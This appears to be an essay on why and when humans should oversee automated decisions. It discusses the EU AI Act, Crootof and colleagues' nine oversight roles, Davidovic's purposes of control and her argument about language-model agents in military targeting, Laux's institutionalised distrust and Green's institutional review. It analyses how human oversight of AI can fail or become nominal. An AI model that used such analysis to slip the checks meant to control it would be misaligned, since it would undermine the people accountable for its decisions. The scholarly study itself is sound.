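A "reason" for a policy can mean why someone adopted it, which explains the policy, or something that counts in its favour, which justifies it. The benefits agency may keep its caseworker because a minister wants something to tell parliament. That explains her post but doesn't justify it to claimants.

The EU's AI Act has an explanatory reason of this sort. In-Mind points out that human oversight under the Act is also meant to build trust, so that people and organisations adopt AI and Europe gains the economic benefits. Wanting people to adopt a technology does not show that they need protection from it. That aim could support oversight indirectly if the oversight worked and so made people's trust warranted. If the oversight fails, the same policy encourages people to trust something that may harm them.

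The same fact can both explain why a human has a role and justify it, but sometimes the explanation and the justification differ. A union's bargaining power may explain why an automated lorry still has a driver, while the fact that some towns depend on drivers' wages may justify keeping one. One way to test a justification is to ask whether the organisation could give its reason openly to the people the decision affects. It could tell them "We kept a caseworker because our software often misreads seasonal work", but not "We kept her so that you would blame her".

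Police use of face recognition shows why it matters to identify the right defect. Crootof and colleagues consider a regulator who fears false arrests and wants a human to check the matches. The human could correct errors, counter bias or slow down surveillance. More cynically, the human could help shield the system from legal challenge. But they add that many objections to face recognition concern the power it gives to police forces that are already powerful and hard to hold to account. They doubt that a human in the loop would help with this, and they think people could plausibly see it as "ethics washing".

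Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's data also showed that it used the system almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. If detectives had caught every false match, they would have prevented the arrest, but the surveillance would have continued and would have been harder to oppose. Green concludes that better oversight can entrench a system whose critics object to its purpose. This is right about critics who want a ban, but people at risk of false arrest would still benefit from careful detectives.

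### The nine roles and four questions

The table applies the tests in the second premise to each role. The answers are based on the arguments for each role, but Crootof and colleagues do not present them this way.

| Role | What creates the need | To whom it is owed | Why a person | When the need ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The system makes errors | Decision subjects, and whoever else pays for errors | Only if she removes more errors than she adds, and repairs or audits would not do as well | When the system does as well without her |
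| Resilience | The system can fail dangerously | Anyone the failure could hurt | Only if she would notice failures that an automatic shutdown would miss | When automatic protection is as reliable |
| Justificatory | The decision rests on facts or judgements that someone could dispute | Decision subject | Only if software cannot give the real reasons, or if somebody has to vouch for them | When people can get and test true reasons without her |
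| Dignitary | A grave decision may treat someone as an object | Decision subject | In the strong form, because only a person can show the respect required; in the weak form, only if she listens better than software | Never in the strong form; in the weak form, when software listens as well |
| Accountability | Harm may occur with nobody answerable | Victims and the public | Blame requires a person, but it need not be the reviewer | When someone with real control already answers for the system |
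| Friction | Speed causes damage | Anyone the speed could hurt | Seldom, because a timer or cap can also slow things down | When a limit on speed is in place |
| Warm body | Someone would lose a job | Reviewer | Only a person can hold a job, but other work or income might meet the need | When the reviewer has an acceptable alternative |
| Interface | People cannot use the system | Its users | Only while the program is harder to deal with than a person | When people can use the program themselves |
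| Stand-in | Someone wants to show that something has been done | Nobody | No reason | There was no need to begin with |

Only the strong form of the dignitary role requires a human to make the decision however good the software becomes. It is also the most contested, since Huq and Zarsky reject it. The accountability role requires a human too, but a manager who never sees individual case files might fill it better than the caseworker. Most of the other roles justify a human reviewer only if the reviewer does something better than the software, and that might change as the software improves.

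The alternatives that Crootof and colleagues mention at the end of their article support this reading. To reduce errors, a regulator can require risk assessments before a system goes into use and audits afterwards. To obtain justifications, it can make companies disclose why they automated a decision. It can promote accountability by making industry pay for the harm its technology causes, and dignity by giving people a right to contest decisions. Crootof and colleagues suggest that these measures could complement or replace a human in the loop. So even the four roles that sound most like good reasons for oversight do not by themselves show that a reviewer is necessary.

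A defender of the AI Act could reply that a person is needed because the organisation has already tried everything else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the oversight that the Act requires as a way to mitigate residual risks, which technical safeguards cannot eliminate. This is a better justification than simply naming a corrective role, because it compares human oversight with the alternatives. But it shows only that some risk remains. A reviewer might be unable to reduce that risk, particularly if neither engineers nor tests could find the remaining errors.

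Practitioners disagree about how long human oversight is needed. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner supports keeping humans in the loop in the energy industry at first, but expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. The study contrasts this with a defence project, where national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do.

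The energy practitioner sees oversight as a response to a defect, and a good enough record could remove the need for it. But confidence can grow just because nothing has gone wrong yet, which isn't good evidence, so a company that plans to release its reviewers should decide beforehand what error rate, over how many cases, would be enough. The defence requirement rests on something closer to a moral claim. The project must have a responsible human because the law requires one, and the law might be justified by the belief that someone should answer for every killing, which no improvement in accuracy would refute.

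### Five purposes of human control

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic comes closer to giving reasons. In 2023 she argued that calls for "meaningful human control" usually leave out what the control is for, and that its purpose should determine the human's place in the process and what the human needs to know. She listed five common purposes, which the last column of the table matches to the nine roles.

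| Purpose | Where it puts the human | Nearest roles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever testing shows that a human reduces harm | Corrective, resilience, and friction where speed is dangerous |
| Responsibility and accountability | Anywhere, provided that the assignment is clear | Accountability |
| Morality and dignity | At the last step, as the direct cause of a death or other grave outcome | Dignitary |
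| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people the system affects | None; justificatory and dignitary overlap with it |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the human will be visible | Stand-in, and justificatory where the reasons are only for show |

Different purposes can require a human to make different decisions. If an army wants a human for safety, and tests show that people help most when they decide whether to deploy a weapon at all, a human should make that decision. On most accounts of dignity, a human would instead have to make the final decision to kill. One officer could make both decisions, but an army that had never stated its purposes would not know that it needed both.

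Davidovic also separates accountability from responsibility. Accountability sometimes requires only that people can find out why a system chose one result over another, and software that explains the system may be enough. Responsibility requires a human, since for now nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. She allows that even an arbitrary assignment of control might establish responsibility if everyone knows about it. That is plausible for compensation but much less so for blame, because announcing that a caseworker will take the blame does not give the caseworker the time or information to prevent a mistake.

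Democratic engagement has no clear counterpart among the nine roles because the humans it puts in control are not reviewers. In Davidovic's example, a prisoner may want to challenge a risk score used in a parole decision, and an official in a justificatory role could help by explaining the score. But Davidovic also means that people should understand such systems well enough to consent or object to their use, including whether a parole board should use risk scores at all, and a reviewer cannot give that consent for them. Rahwan's "society in the loop" is closer, since it gives the public a say in the system's goals.

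The warm body and interface roles, however, do not fit any of the five purposes. Protecting a driver's job, for example, is not a way to control a lorry. A list about control can reasonably omit these roles, but the omission means that neither list contains the other.

A list of purposes doesn't complete a justification for oversight either. Institutional stability may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic suggests that a self-driving vehicle might keep a human backup who makes no measurable difference to safety, because pedestrians trust the vehicle more with one. Her point is that such reasons should shape the design, and she says that whether they are good reasons is less relevant. Even when the purpose is safety, an agency would still have to show that its software was unsafe and that a person would make it safer.

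### Purposes, types and targets in war

Davidovic (2025) extended the proposal in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*. She argued that humans can exert control over AI-enabled weapons in various ways, and that policies to reduce the weapons' risks will not be usable without a careful taxonomy of those ways. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, the taxonomy should cover the purposes and types of human involvement, as well as its targets, meaning the things a policy applies to.

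Purposes are the reasons for oversight, and types of involvement roughly cover a human's position and function. Targets, the things a human oversees, are a useful addition because a rule about "human control of debt recovery" might apply to each letter, the calculation behind the letters or the decision to buy the software. An agency could comply by having someone sign the letters, without anyone examining the calculation.

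A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 showed how easily the purpose of human oversight is overlooked. Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons worsened the dispute. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) accepts that this limit may be ethically valuable, but objects that it seems to make the mere presence of an authorising human the central safeguard. Naming an officer may go some way towards ensuring that someone answers for an attack, but if the purpose is to spare civilians, the officer has to be able to tell when the system has chosen the wrong target.

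In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models will often make this impossible. Armies want to use such agents to combine information from many sensors because the agents take initiative, interpret ambiguous evidence, set their own intermediate goals and remember earlier events. In her example, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and asks which one. The agent might notice that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It might also direct other sensors to look again, and decide for itself when it has enough evidence.

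By the time the commander sees an answer, the agent has already decided what to look for, which data to use and when to stop. Davidovic concludes that human judgement has little real effect in these parts of the process, and that armies cannot justifiably use such agents there for the foreseeable future. She considers a ban but rejects it as unrealistic.

The energy practitioner imagines that the need for oversight will end once the machine has improved enough to work without a human. Davidovic thinks the need remains even when the human can no longer meet it, so people should stop using the machine. Green similarly argues that if officials do not trust government software without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

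However, her conclusion depends on the premise that ethical use of such weapons requires human judgement suited to the context, which she takes from existing international proposals for governing them. Someone who thought the requirement existed only to reduce civilian deaths could reply that a more accurate agent would do this without the commander. To answer, she would need to show either that the agents are not more accurate or that human judgement matters for another reason, such as the dignity of the people an attack may kill.

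### Power, and the habit of answering for it

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a reason for oversight that does not depend on AI making errors. A system may classify every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applies. Explanation, human review and appeal would therefore still be needed if AI became more reliable, because they show who has authority and keep decisions open to revision. The paper adds that people have to practise explaining, reviewing and challenging decisions. If AI leaves them too few occasions to do so, an institution could keep producing safe results but lose the habits that make it accountable.

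Mitchell and colleagues fear that reviewers will lose the skill to catch an agent's mistakes. That loss would stop mattering if the agent stopped making mistakes, but the habit of answering for decisions would still matter, because officials could still apply an unjust rule accurately. The public is owed institutions that can answer to it, only people can practise answering, and the need lasts as long as people are supposed to govern. Together these reasons give a fairly complete justification for oversight, but they do not require a person to review every file. An agency might preserve the habit better by having officials defend a few dozen decisions a year in open hearings than by having them sign ten thousand letters.

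Individual reviewers are also poorly suited to checking concentrated power when they work for the institution that holds it. A detective who checks face matches, for example, works for the police force whose power worries critics. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the design of AI systems should have as a foundational part the principles of judicial review, the power of courts to examine what the rest of government has done. A court is a better model than an individual reviewer because it does not report to the body it checks.

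### Laux's institutionalised distrust

If the problem is power, the people who oversee AI need to be checked too. Johann Laux, Baum's co-author on gates and switches, developed this idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's "paradox of democracy". Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let citizens sue because officials may be incompetent or dishonest. These precautions, though based on distrust, give citizens good reason to trust the government. Laux wants to build the same distrust into human oversight.

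He distinguishes overseers who can affect the initial decision, such as the caseworker, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor. Both kinds may lack the competence to judge the system, and both may have bad incentives. He proposes six principles in response:

- **Justification:** an organisation should show that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors should rotate, so that they do not go easy on a company in order to be hired again.
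- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, in case one of them is biased or corrupt.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body should be able to expand its authority unchecked.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people should be able to appeal, and overseers may have to answer for failures.
- **Transparency:** the public should know how the oversight works, and whether the human involvement is real.

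The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates out after two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how the software fails. Group decisions can also go wrong, because members may copy one another's mistakes.

Laux, writing about the draft AI Act, suggests that its two-person check on biometric matches may be a guard against overseers with bad motives rather than the friction it looks like, since a corrupt officer would have to persuade a second one. If the aim were more accurate judgement, he thinks there should be at least three people, because two are almost always too few to gain much from combining their views. The number of people needed would therefore depend on the rule's purpose, which the draft did not state.

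The Act that lawmakers eventually adopted also reflects some distrust of human overseers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it surprising that a law names this bias explicitly, and describes the provision as a vague recognition that overseers are fallible. Laux's principles would go further, because warning overseers about automation bias doesn't stop employers from rewarding them for agreeing with the machine.

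*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* describes distrust as a form of vigilance that can keep institutions in check. This need not mean expecting the worst of everyone. The paper also notes that people can trust and distrust the same thing in different respects. The benefits agency can trust its software to add up wages but not to recognise seasonal work. It can trust the caseworker to spot an odd case, but perhaps not at the end of a long day.

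Laux points out that anyone with power over a decision, human or machine, may be incompetent or badly motivated, which the lists of roles mostly take for granted. This is a better reason for checks in general than for human checks on software, since an automated monitor might be the best check on a tired caseworker. Laux resists that conclusion, saying that the essence of human oversight is to keep technology under human control and that his principles are not an argument for removing humans. But he does not argue that human control is valuable apart from protecting safety and rights, so a critic who thought software could protect both would have little reason to accept his position.

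Another problem is who checks the last overseer. Laux proposes that institutions of similar competence check one another, and he thinks competition between providers of oversight could help. Competition seems risky if the companies under review choose their auditors, because the auditors may compete by being lenient. Having a public body assign auditors at random would avoid this.

### Green's institutional oversight

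Green thinks the agency should justify the software before anyone discusses who should oversee it. He also thinks human oversight policies lack a clear goal, and cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision on risk scores in sentencing as an example. The court praised the scores for helping judges reach better decisions, but it upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them. The court had not settled whether the judges' role was to use the score or to protect defendants from it.

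His alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be unacceptable, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, be open to inspection, and be reliable enough for the stakes.

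| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Whether a claimant received too much money is mainly a question of fact, so deciding it takes fairly little discretion. The agency's software would not count as trustworthy while it averaged seasonal earnings. Caseworkers should therefore make the decisions, and use the software's flags only if research showed that they helped. If engineers repaired the calculation and the software passed its tests, the software could make most of the decisions. Green warns that too much human involvement might then make the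 decisions worse.

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find out where the combination fails, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would then keep monitoring the system in use, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Until there is evidence to the contrary, he would assume that human oversight does not work.

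In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on a technology's proposed uses and effects, discuss them at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

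This procedure covers much of what the lists leave out. The agency has to identify what is wrong with the software, consider repairing or abandoning it, and prove that human involvement improves the results. The procedure also makes democratic engagement a defined part of the process, and makes it harder for managers to blame a caseworker for a system the managers chose. However, its tests are less suited to deciding what people are owed. An experiment can show whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the flags than without them, but not whether a claimant is owed a hearing.

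Public approval only partly makes up for this, since most voters will never claim benefits or pick fruit for a living. They might approve software that saves money but harms the people who do. The fruit picker would still need a right to challenge the decision in her own case, and someone with the power to change it.
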